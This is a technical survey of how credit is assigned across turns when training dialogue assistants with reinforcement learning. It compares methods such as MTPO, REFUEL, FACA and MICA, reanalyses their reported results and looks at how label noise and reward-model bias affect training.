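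Researchers also can't return a real traveller to turn 2. They can restart a simulated one, but they need to restore any hidden instructions or goals as well as the transcript. Zhang notes that even with a single model, feeding the text back in doesn't restore the model's exact internal state and can add noise.

Using recorded conversations avoids restarting anything, but Zhang shows that the text alone may not reveal whether a reply helped or hurt. Suppose half of all travellers are in a hurry, and the assistant knows which ones from a customer profile that the transcript omits. It offers hotels to those in a hurry and asks the others about their budget, and every booking succeeds. The hotels might have worked for everyone, while the question would have driven away the hurried travellers. It is also possible that the question would have worked for everyone and the hotels would have failed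 with travellers who weren't in a hurry. Both possibilities produce the same transcripts, so no amount of this data can show which reply is better on average.

This difficulty arises when the transcript leaves out something that influenced the reply, as in old customer-service chats where human agents could see an account history that wasn't recorded. If the transcript contains everything the policy saw, and the policy sometimes gives each reply, then chance decides which travellers get the question, much as in a randomised trial.

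A third approach is to find separate conversations that reach the same state and compare what happened next. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) cites two methods, GiGPO and HGPO, that rely on repeated states or groups of states. This makes sense for an agent that keeps returning to the same web page, but in dialogue the state is the whole transcript, and two conversations will almost never match word for word after the first reply.

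Researchers could create the matches by trying several replies from every state they reach, but the number of branches then grows exponentially. Four replies per turn give 1,024 conversations after five turns and over a million after ten. Zhang and colleagues reject such trees as impractical. Their objection doesn't apply to branching from only a few turns of one conversation, as some methods do to compare conversations with a shared beginning. *TRACE* (2026) assigns rewards to individual turns without using value models, sampled continuations or repeated states.

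*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original rewards, while using its Q-values may not. Q-values count the same expected success again at every turn, whereas advantages count only the changes in it. For example, a failed conversation with Q-values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 totals 3.6, while a successful one with 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 totals only 3.4. The guarantee for advantages still weakens as conversations get longer, because the possible loss from errors in estimating them grows in proportion to the number of steps.

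### Do outcomes need much more data than step labels?

Jia and colleagues dispute, for training on a fixed dataset, the common assumption among researchers that learning from outcomes takes far more data than learning from a label on each step. They assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the learner receives only the total. The learner fits a reward model whose step rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on those step rewards.

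Such a model could give turn 2 one point too many and turn 4 one point too few, and still get the total right. Their proof relies on different conversations passing through the same state. If some conversations reach the same state at turn 3 after a different turn 2, and others leave it with a different turn 4, the two errors don't always occur together. Some totals are then wrong, and fitting the model to the data corrects the errors.

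For a dataset of n conversations, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C/n)

where C is the largest ratio between the policy's probability of reaching a certain state and giving a certain reply, and the probability of this under the policy that produced the data. The required amount of data grows in proportion to C · H³. Methods that see every step reward also need data in proportion to C, so outcomes cost at most a polynomial factor in the number of turns.

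Dialogue meets these conditions poorly. If the state is the full transcript, conversations that have diverged never share a state again, so the argument about errors that no longer occur together does not apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for language models that treat each token as a step. C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole outputs, which can grow exponentially with the number of turns, like the transcript ratio in Gao and colleagues' limit.

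Keeping the policy close to the one that produced the data would limit C. A shorter description of the state, such as the traveller's dates, budget and current plan, would also limit it, because many transcripts would then count as the same state. But a shorter description could leave out something that affects both the reply and the outcome, such as the traveller's growing impatience.

The theorem also has a version for preferences between whole conversations. It multiplies the error bound by M · e^(2M), where M is the range of possible total rewards. With a range of 1 the factor is about 7, but if each of five turns can add a full point, it is about 110,000. The factor grows exponentially because, under the Bradley-Terry model, judges almost always choose a much better conversation over a worse one, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is. A separate guarantee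 for DPO requires that each reply always lead to the same next state, which is not true of conversations with people.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects new conversations as it improves. It gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially more data when it learns from outcomes than when it learns from a reward for each step. The algorithm requires that a single dataset could cover every policy the learner might try, and that the learner's models can represent the true rewards and Q-values and some intermediate calculations.

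They then construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes far more data than learning from the reward for each step. If d is the number of features that determine the rewards, a learner given the reward for each step needs data roughly in proportion to d². With only the total reward, the amount needed grows exponentially with d, even if the learner is also given how each action changes the state. This doesn't contradict their positive result, since at least one of its conditions must fail badly in the constructed problem. The example shows that a short conversation doesn't guarantee that outcomes will be enough, though nobody has shown that real dialogue resembles this problem.

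Chen and colleagues' algorithm estimates rewards and Q-values together. The usual RLHF procedure fits the reward model first, which they found can fail. In the worst case, a mistaken reward model keeps leading the learner into conversations that contain no evidence of the mistake, so more data never helps.

Their analysis allows noisy rewards if the observed reward for a conversation is correct on average. Random flips with probability ε don't quite meet this condition, because they change an average reward of r to ε + (1 − 2ε)r. But they preserve the ranking of conversations by average reward, so the result should still hold after rescaling, with about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. Rescaling can't remove errors that depend on the content of the conversation.

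## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

When judges compare whole conversations, training has to derive updates for every turn from a single verdict. Researchers have either compared conversations that share only an opening request, or gone back to one turn, finished the conversation in two ways from there, and compared the results.

### A policy that no other policy beats

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every conversation has a score, but a group of judges may have preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three travel plans in the order cheap, fast, comfortable, another third in the order fast, comfortable, cheap, and the rest in the order comfortable, cheap, fast. Two-thirds of the judges then prefer the cheap plan to the fast one, two-thirds prefer the fast one to the comfortable one, and two-thirds prefer the comfortable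 one to the cheap one. A reward model fitted to these labels would give all three plans the same score.

Lang and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two conversations with the same opening and predicts the probability P that a judge would prefer one to the other. Without scores to maximize, they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the example, an assistant that offers each plan a third of the time qualifies, because it wins exactly half of its comparisons with any of the three.

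Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), searches for this policy through self-play, which means that the policy competes against itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy holds two conversations with a simulated user, both from the same opening.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other.
3. A value model helps to estimate an advantage for every reply.
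4. Training updates the policy with these advantages, under the usual KL penalty.

The Q-value changes accordingly. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

Q(sₕ, yₕ) = E[P(whole conversation ≻ π′) | sₕ, yₕ, then π]

where P(whole conversation ≻ π′) is the probability that the conversation beats one written by the rival policy π′. In self-play, the rival is the current policy.

The rival's conversation starts from the opening request, not from sₕ. In the trip conversation, correcting the dates at turn 3 may be the best possible reply at that point and still have a low Q-value, because the rival may never have got the dates wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that choosing replies with higher Q-values at each turn improves the policy's win rate over whole conversations.

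They also prove that the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/t over t rounds. The proof assumes exact Q-values and a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for every transcript. A language model meets neither condition. The bound can also grow with the cube of the number of turns.

If labels flip at random with probability ε, a preference model trained on enough data learns ε + (1 − 2ε)P instead of the true preference probability P. The same formula applies to the average win rate of one policy over another. At a flip rate of 20%, a policy that wins 60% of its comparisons appears to win 56%, and one that wins 50% still appears to win 50%. The flips therefore don't change the equilibrium when there is no KL penalty. When there is one, they have the same effect as multiplying its strength by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.7 at a flip rate of 20%.

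Reward models don't have this property, because flips shrink large score gaps more than small ones. For example, if one policy's conversations score 0 or 3 equally often and another's always score 1.4, the first has the higher average, 1.5. But if a reward model learns from comparisons with a conversation that scores 0, and 20% of the labels flip, the averages become 0.61 and 0.76, so the second policy ranks higher. Preference models have this advantage only when flips are random. If most judges make the same mistake about some kind of conversation, the equilibrium changes too.

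### Tests with lessons and car sales

Lang and colleagues built a test called Education Dialogue, in which the policy plays a teacher and another model plays a student. The teacher has to find out how the student learns best, for example through discussion. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations used to train smaller models for both roles. Gemini Ultra, rather than people, also supplied the preference labels, using a description of good teaching that included clear explanations and encouragement to ask questions.

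The researchers compared training on whole conversations with training on single-turn labels. For these labels, a model saw two possible replies at one turn and judged which would be better for the conversation overall, much as developers often ask human raters to do. Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 conversations from each trained teacher:

| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
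|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations against RLHF on single turns | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against RLHF on single turns | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The MTPO results are for a variant that mixes the current policy with the reference model during self-play. This variant did better than the basic version, perhaps because the mixture produces more varied conversations to compare. For the smaller teacher, whole-conversation labels alone gave only a slight advantage, and most of the improvement came with the preference model and self-play.

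For another baseline, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies, compared the two complete conversations, and used the result as the label for the single turn. A smaller judge preferred the teacher trained on these labels to the one trained on ordinary single-turn labels only 48.5% of the time, so the change didn't help. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated as the policy changes.

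The researchers' stated goal was to match Gemini's preferences, so Gemini's labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore tested multi-turn training, but not label noise or whether a human student would learn more.

In their second test, Car Dealer, the policy tries to sell a car for as much as possible. The reward is objective: the sale price, which a model extracts from the transcript. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate preference labels from the prices, so the conversation with the lower price was sometimes labeled as preferred, mostly when the prices were close. They didn't vary how often this happened.

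When training used the prices directly, ordinary reinforcement learning earned an average reward of 58.4 and MTPO earned 57.1. When training used preference labels instead, RLHF earned 53.2 and MTPO earned 58.6. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.3.

MTPO's 5.4-point lead over RLHF is surprising because the labels followed the formula the reward model assumes. Lang and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalize better. However, MTPO also did better with a learned preference model than with exact preferences. A learned model can't contain more information about the price than the price itself, so differences of a point or two may come from training details.

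### Two endings from the same beginning

MTPO needs a value model to divide the credit for a conversation among its turns. Gao and colleagues avoid this with REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future". Its pairs of conversations are identical up to a randomly chosen turn. Each example takes five steps:

1. Choose a conversation length H between one and five, and a turn h within it.
2. Have the current policy talk to a simulated user for H turns.
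3. Return to turn h, sample a second reply to the same transcript, and finish the conversation again.
4. Score both whole conversations with a reward model.
5. Train the policy so that the change in its relative preference for the two replies matches the difference in score.

Let y and y′ be the two replies, s the transcript they share, r and r′ the final scores, and π_t the policy at the start of the round. Step 5 minimises the average of

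[ (1/η) · ( ln(π(y | s)/π_t(y | s)) − ln(π(y′ | s)/π_t(y′ | s)) ) − (r − r′) ]²

where η sets the size of the step. If one reply leads to a score one point higher, the training target multiplies its odds over the other reply by e^η.

The method works because a Q-value is, by definition, the average final reward after a given reply. The score r comes from one conversation that continued from y, so its expected value is Q(s, y), and the expected value of r′ is Q(s, y′). Therefore

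E[r − r′ | s, y, y′] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

A single difference depends heavily on luck, but the choice that minimises squared error is the average, so the luck cancels over many examples.

The left-hand side of the loss comes from the same algebra as DPO, with Q-values in place of scores and π_t in place of the reference model. The term Z(s) cancels because both replies follow the same transcript. If the conversations had diverged before turn h, the transcripts would differ, Z would not cancel, and the difference in score would include the effects of earlier turns. The shared beginning also keeps the careless travel plan from getting credit just because the conversation was already going well.

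Suppose REFUEL compares a reply with the right dates to one with the wrong dates at turn 2 of the trip, and the two lead to success 90% and 60% of the time. The reply with the right dates will win 36% of the comparisons, lose 6% and tie 58%, so the average difference in final reward is 0.3. It takes about 15 such pairs for this average to reach twice its standard error. If 20% of the final rewards flip at random, the average difference falls to 0.18 and the number of pairs needed rises to 54. A policy that gets the dates right 80% of the time will produce a pair with one right and one wrong reply only 32% of the time.

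The estimate is unbiased only for the rewards that the method receives. If the reward model adds the same undeserved bonus to both conversations in a pair, the bonus cancels. But if the reply with the wrong dates has a breezy tone, and the reward model adds an average of 0.4 undeserved points to conversations that continue from it, the expected difference becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and training favours the wrong dates. Collecting more conversations would only make this wrong estimate more precise. An overly cooperative simulated user can cause a similar error.

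### Where REFUEL's gains came from

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on reasoning questions from a dataset called UltraInteract. A public reward model scored the conversations. The main comparison was with REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of regression. Some versions of REBEL trained on recorded earlier turns and others on turns the policy had written itself. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy with the original model on 500 test items:

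| Method | Earlier turns | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Recorded | Last | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REBEL | Recorded | Any | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REBEL | Policy's own | Last | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL, first round | Policy's own | Any | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
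| REFUEL, second round | Policy's own | Any | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no added training | – | – | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

For 500 items, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods is about 3.1 points if their errors are independent. It may be smaller here because both methods were tested on the same questions.

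At turn 5, REFUEL's first round was 11 points ahead of last-turn REBEL trained with recorded earlier turns, a gap of more than three standard errors. It was only 1.6 points ahead of last-turn REBEL trained on conversations it generated itself, about half a standard error. REFUEL's 4-point lead over the much larger Llama-3.1-70B could also be due to chance, so the paper's claim that the small model outperforms the large one in long conversations has weak support.

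Training on the policy's own conversations accounts for between 44% and 85% of the 11-point gain, depending on the order in which the two changes are made. On its own, it raised REBEL from 48.4% to 57.8%. Starting instead with training on any turn adds 6.2 points, and switching to the policy's own conversations then adds only 4.8. The same switch added 3.6 points at turn 5 for last-turn training with DPO and with another method, RLOO.

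The two sets of training examples also differed in conversation length. Only 3.2% of the examples for last-turn REBEL with recorded histories had five turns, while 53.9% had one. When the policy generated its own conversations, each length made up about 20% of the examples. Some of the improvement at turn 5 may therefore have come from more training on long conversations, regardless of how the earlier turns were generated. The difference in length could also explain why training on recorded histories gave better results at turn 1. A recorded dataset with equal numbers of each length would have separated the two effects.

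In a second experiment, the user's messages came from recorded conversations and didn't respond to what the assistant said. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's data, against 80.2% for REBEL trained only on the last turn, with its own earlier replies in the history. On UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%, a gap of more than two standard errors. REBEL trained on any turn, with recorded replies in the history, won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, so training on earlier turns doesn't always help.

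The reward model's scores also differed from GPT-4's judgments. On UltraInteract, last-turn REBEL with recorded histories got the highest average reward, 0.93, compared with 0.87 for REFUEL, but won only 70.4% of GPT-4's comparisons. The experiment can't show whether the reward model or GPT-4 was closer to what people would prefer. Gao and colleagues did not flip any labels or vary the quality of the reward model.

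### Wrong labels from unlucky continuations

Researchers can also use continuations to make ordinary preference labels. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal that the assistant couldn't see. To score a reply, they simulated up to a few more turns and rated the resulting conversation for task success, length, and how engaging an AI judge found it. The average rating estimates the reply's Q-value. They then ranked the possible replies at each turn to make preference pairs for DPO.

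This procedure can produce wrong labels even if the judge never makes a mistake, because a good reply may have an unlucky continuation. For the right and wrong dates at turn 2 of the trip, with ties broken at random, the flip rates would be:

| Continuations from each reply | Labels that favour the wrong dates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 8 | 8% |

A finer scale than success or failure would change these numbers, but a developer who samples fewer continuations will usually still get noisier labels. This noise may also have contributed to the poor result for labels made with hindsight in Education Dialogue. Luck affects REFUEL too, but its loss uses the size of the score difference, whereas a preference label records only the direction. A tie pulls REFUEL's estimated difference towards zero. However, errors from luck average out over many pairs, unlike a reward model's bias.

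Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and compared it with the same model prompted to ask follow-up questions:

| Task and measure | Prompted model | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Document editing, text overlap with the target (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming, share of code that passed | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5%, but this is relative to low starting scores. If the mathematics test used all 200 problems the researchers sampled, correct answers rose from 25 to 33, an increase of little more than one standard error. Engagement scores rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing. This is less surprising, because training directly rewarded an AI judge's rating of engagement.

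A further comparison, on document editing, gives better evidence for looking ahead. The researchers applied the same mix of ratings either immediately after a reply or after one, two or three simulated turns. Rating after simulated turns gave better results, and adding more turns generally helped.

Wu and colleagues also tested their model in a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. The model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. These results are stronger evidence of a practical benefit than a simulated user's success rate. They are evidence about multi-turn training rather than label noise, since the researchers varied how much of the future conversation the reward took into account but not how many judgments were wrong.

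### Training pairs that differ at every turn

MTPO, REFUEL and multi-turn RLHF all depend on a model that can judge a complete conversation. Public preference datasets provide little training for this, because most of their pairs contain a single turn or differ only in the last one. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated pairs that differ over several turns.

They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the beginning of an existing conversation in two versions, playing both user and assistant. In the better version, the assistant answered normally. In the worse version, it rewrote each request as a related but different one and gave a good answer to that instead. For instance, a traveller who asked for hotels near the station might get a well-written list of restaurants near the station. The transcript included the unsuitable answer but not the rewritten request.

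The method produced about 31,000 pairs. Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on these and 73,000 existing pairs. They had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to choose which to keep. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those selected by a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. Adding the new pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mostly of single replies, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

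Gemini wrote the new training pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the result, so the reward model may have learned preferences specific to Gemini. The reward model also only had to choose among replies to the same transcript, never between two whole conversations. The experiment had no control that added pairs differing in a single turn. Such a control mattered in Graf and colleagues' experiment, where conversations cut down to one turn gave most of the benefit.

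Pairs that differ at every turn are also unusually easy to judge, because a reward model could rank them correctly from any one of the new replies. It wouldn't need to detect that a conversation with four good replies had gone wrong at turn 2. Pairs with a single bad turn in different positions would be better training for detecting such errors.

Li and colleagues use "injecting controlled noise" to refer to the deliberately worse replies, not to wrong labels. They assumed that the normal conversation was always better, so the true flip rate depends on how often that assumption was false. For example, Gemini might have rewritten an unclear request in a way that led to a more useful answer.

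### Do judgments of turns and conversations agree?

If labels on single turns could predict preferences between whole conversations, developers could collect whichever kind was cheaper or more reliable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTERMT* with human judgments of conversations that mixed text and images. Annotators rated single turns on four qualities, such as whether the text matched the images, and whole conversations on five, including whether the assistant kept track of the context. The dataset has 32,459 sets of human preference annotations.

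Chen and colleagues trained judge models on either turn-level or conversation-level preference labels and tested them on the other kind. Each kind helped to predict the other, and predicting turn-level preferences from conversation-level labels was easier than the reverse. They suggest that preferences about whole conversations reflect a user's stable aims, while preferences about turns depend more on the immediate context. Overall, however, they matched human preferences better by modelling single turns than by modelling whole conversations directly.

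This seems to conflict with Education Dialogue, where whole-conversation labels led to better teachers. But Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicted human judgments and didn't train an assistant on those predictions. Their four turn-level questions were about qualities an annotator can see at once, such as image quality. None was about whether a reply would prove useful later, so the result doesn't show that annotators would recognise the value of the budget question at turn 1. Chen and colleagues also found that replies with high individual ratings could still drift from what the user wanted and leave out important steps.

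Their results are discouraging for developers who want AI judges to label whole conversations. AI annotators agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. In a separate pairwise test, five leading models matched the human choice only 50–55% of the time on average, for both turns and conversations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and judging images adds a difficulty that text conversations don't have.

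Chen and colleagues added no wrong labels of their own, but the agreement rates give a rough idea of how many extra labels such judges might require. If the human choices were always right, 55% agreement would mean a flip rate of 45%. Even if those flips were random, training would need about 100 times as many labels as with no flips. Some of the disagreement probably comes from human mistakes and differences in taste, so the true number may be lower.

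## Giving each turn its own reward

Rewarding each turn separately does part of the credit assignment in advance. Suppose a judge checks the trip dates at turn 2 and is wrong 20% of the time. If the policy gets the dates right 80% of the time, it takes about 11 conversations for the difference in average turn reward between right and wrong dates to reach twice its standard error. Using final outcomes instead takes about 60 conversations, even if every outcome is recorded correctly.

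The drawback is that a five-turn conversation has five judgments that can be wrong instead of one. Judges often disagree about single turns, and they have to rate each turn before they know how the conversation ends.

### The user's next reaction

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward for each turn from the user's next message. Its method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), trains customer-service assistants that can use tools such as a reservations database. It treats everything the assistant does between two user messages as one turn.

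The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the user. With every message, it also outputs a private label for the message's purpose, which the assistant never sees. The method converts this label into a number f:

| The user's reaction | f |
|---|---|
| Agrees to a proposal, gives information the assistant asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Is vague, or the simulator's output is malformed | 0 |
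| Asks for clarification, objects to a proposal, or changes the request | −1 |

The policy holds eight conversations from the same request. At each turn number, the method compares f across the conversations that got that far:

A_turn = (f − mean of f) / standard deviation of f

It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final outcome:

A = A_outcome + λ · A_turn

Suppose four of eight trip conversations end in a correct booking, so A_outcome is +1 for those four and −1 for the other four. At turn 2, two travellers object to wrong dates and six confirm the right ones. The objections give A_turn = −1.73 and the confirmations give +0.58. With λ = 0.5, wrong dates in a conversation that later succeeded get 1 − 0.87 = +0.13, instead of +1 from the outcome alone. Right dates in a conversation that later failed get −0.71 instead of −1. Both values move in the right direction,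 but the wrong dates are still rewarded and the right dates are still penalized.

Reactions can also provide a signal when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail, which makes the outcome advantage zero for every turn. This happened in 39% of the eight-conversation groups in one training run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 31% of those in a run with a 14-billion-parameter model.

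The coding of reactions has systematic errors, several of which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An unnecessary question earns +1 if the user answers it, and a correct refusal earns −1 if the user objects. They cap λ at 0.5 to keep the outcome dominant, and by their measure the reactions made up about a third of the total size of the advantages. But reactions can still outweigh the outcome on individual turns. Suppose half the conversations in a large group refuse a request correctly and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half give in and succeed only 50% of the time. The outcomes favour refusing by 0.87 on average. If users always object to the refusal and always welcome the concession, the reactions favour giving in by 1.0, so training makes the policy more likely to give in.

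### Where the gains came from

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on airline and retail tasks and compared FACA with a version that used only outcomes. Both versions had the same simulated user, starting model and training settings. The outcome reward came from the final state of the database, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

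| Test sets | 8B, outcomes only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcomes only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Telecom, τ²-bench | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Telecom, τ³-bench | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |
| Average of the other seven | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

FACA had the higher overall average in every pair of runs. But the two telecom test sets account for about 64% of the gain for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one. On the original retail test set, a domain that the training covered, FACA did worse with both models.

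The training didn't include telecom tasks. In these tasks, users often have to change a setting on their own phone and report what happened, so their next message shows whether the assistant's instruction worked. But in an airline task, the assistant may make a database error that the user can't see. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that turn rewards help where users can observe the consequences of a reply, rather than wherever conversations are long.

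Much of the larger model's gain may also come from avoiding one repeated mistake. In one pair of runs, FACA solved 73 τ²-bench telecom tasks that the outcome-only policy failed. In 68 of those tasks, the outcome-only policy reached the test's error limit. In the example the researchers examined in detail, it kept trying to operate the user's phone, which only the user could do.

### Corrupting the reactions

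The researchers then corrupted the turn rewards deliberately. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model under each condition:

| Turn reward | λ | Average of all nine test sets | Average of the two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reactions | 0.5 | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Correct reactions, low weight | 0.1 | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| None | 0 | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Reactions shifted by one turn | 0.5 | 33.9% | 29.4% |
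| Random reactions | 0.5 | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed reactions | −0.5 | 15.1% | 17.1% |

This is one of the few direct tests of wrong turn-level signals in multi-turn training. The experiment isolates their effect by changing only the turn rewards and keeping the final reward correct. Randomizing or shifting the reactions erased the whole gain.

The shifted reactions represent a realistic mistake, since users sometimes complain about a reply earlier than the latest one. But the experiment shifted every reaction, and real users would probably refer to an earlier reply only some of the time.

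The experiment also didn't test intermediate flip rates, which are the most relevant for real data. Reversing a random 40% of the reactions would leave an average signal about a fifth as strong, much like lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1. The run with λ = 0.1 still gained two points, so fairly unreliable reactions might help too. But random reversals would add variation that a lower λ doesn't, and a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. The runs with random reactions and with none differed by a similar amount, so we can't tell whether random reactions are worse than none.

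Real users don't label their messages, so a developer would have to infer each reaction from the text, which automatic detectors do unreliably. The simulator's labels also contain information that real reactions often lack. Its instructions include the user's full goal and tell it to agree when the proposed action is right and push back when it is wrong. A real traveller may confirm the wrong dates without noticing the mistake. The results are therefore good evidence that accurate reactions can help assign credit, but they don't show that reactions inferred from real conversations are accurate enough.

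### Immediate and later effects

FACA uses only the next reaction, so it can credit the budget question at turn 1 for the suitable plan at turn 4 only through the outcome. MICA, which Zhang and colleagues developed for emotional support, credits each reply for both its immediate effect and what happens later.

An AI judge tracks how far a simulated user is from having their emotional needs met. It does this on three scales: whether the user feels understood, whether they feel emotionally supported, and whether they feel encouraged to act. The remaining needs on these scales are x, y and z, so the distance is

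φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for turn t is the reduction in this distance, φ before the reply minus φ after it. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2. Zhang and colleagues found this worked better than rewarding the distance itself, which depends heavily on earlier turns. If the reward were based on the distance itself, a poor reply late in a successful conversation could get a better reward than an excellent reply to someone in great distress.

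The method calculates two advantages from these rewards and averages them. The first compares a turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all the other turns in a group of four conversations. The second adds up the rewards from the current turn to the end, with each later turn counting 5% less than the one before. It compares this total only with totals at the same turn number, because the totals change systematically over a conversation.

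GPT- and Claude-style assistants weren't the subject of training here; the researchers trained four smaller open models. They then tested them on EMPA, a set of 30 emotional-support scenarios in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user and judged the replies:

| Model | Before training | GRPO on the summed turn rewards | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
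| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The GRPO version used the same judgments but added them up for each conversation, so the differences between it and MICA come from how the methods assigned credit, not from extra information. Immediate rewards alone, normalized across a whole training batch, accounted for 41% to 74% of MICA's lead over GRPO.

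Looking ahead introduces its own error, because the sum of future rewards depends on how much is left to improve. Ignoring the 5% discount, this sum is the current distance minus the final distance. For example, conversations A and B both start at distance 10. A's first reply brings the user to 4, and the conversation ends at 0. B's first reply achieves nothing, and the conversation ends at 2. From turn 2 onwards, A improves by 4, the most it can, and B improves by 8. B's second reply therefore gets the higher total even though B ended worse, partly because B's first reply left more to improve. Averaging over many conversations reduces this error if good and bad second replies are equally likely to follow each kind of start, but the differences in remaining distance still add noise.

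Zhang and colleagues also trained every model with three AI judges. Changing the judge altered the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. The judges gave rewards of different sizes but mostly agreed on the direction of change, and normalizing the rewards removes much of the difference in size. This suggests that the choice of judge had little effect, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of label noise, because the three judges may share mistakes and the researchers didn't corrupt any judgments.

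### When the outcome uses the same judgments

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use a similar signal for a wider range of emotional situations. Their 2,222 scenarios involve comforting a user, staying firm under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake, and building rapport with a stranger. The simulated user tracks two quantities from 0 to 100, negative emotion a and the state of the relationship t. After each reply, it updates both, and the turn reward is

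r = ½ · (−Δa/100) + ½ · (Δt/100)

where Δa and Δt are the changes. A reply that lowers negative emotion by 10 points and improves the relationship by 4 earns 0.07. The outcome reward depends on the final values of a and t, with 0 for no progress, 1 for reaching a realistic target and −1 for a clear breakdown. The training method centres the turn rewards so that they redistribute credit between turns without changing the outcome signal.

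Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the benchmark from −22.4 to +22.4, and its score on SAGE, another test of emotional support with a simulated user, by 12.4 points. Both results compare the model with itself before training, so on their own they don't separate the effect of turn rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general.

In FACA, a correct outcome can counteract a wrong turn reward, but *EIBench* derives both the turn rewards and the outcome from the same updates to the user's state. If the simulator overrates apologies, every apology earns too high a turn reward, and the error stays in the user's state and raises the outcome too. Independent errors also add up over the conversation, since each update starts from the previous total. MICA's distances have the same property.

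This matters in scenarios about staying firm, where the assistant should refuse an unreasonable demand while keeping the user reasonably calm. The target therefore allows for some remaining frustration, and scores are capped at the target, so the assistant gets no extra reward for making the user happier than that. But the formula doesn't penalize giving in, so training discourages it only if the simulator reacts badly to a concession that a real user might welcome.

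### When turn rewards add little

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, found that a better score for the whole conversation mattered more than different rewards for different turns. They built eight environments, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing games, in which an assistant earns rewards as it makes progress. They used five for training and tested four ways of turning these rewards into credit:

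- **Unchanged:** each turn keeps the reward it earned.
- **Equal:** every turn in a conversation counts the same, as in ordinary GRPO.
- **Future rewards:** each turn gets its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow.
- **Rescaled:** rewards between 0 and 1 become values between 0.5 and 1, so a turn that earned nothing still gets 0.5.

Using the rewards unchanged made training collapse. Most turns earned nothing, including useful ones such as a question that ruled out half the possible answers in a guessing game. In the paper's formula, a turn's advantage is its reward minus the group's average score for whole conversations. A turn with zero reward therefore gets a negative advantage whenever that average is above zero, so training discourages even the questions that helped raise it.

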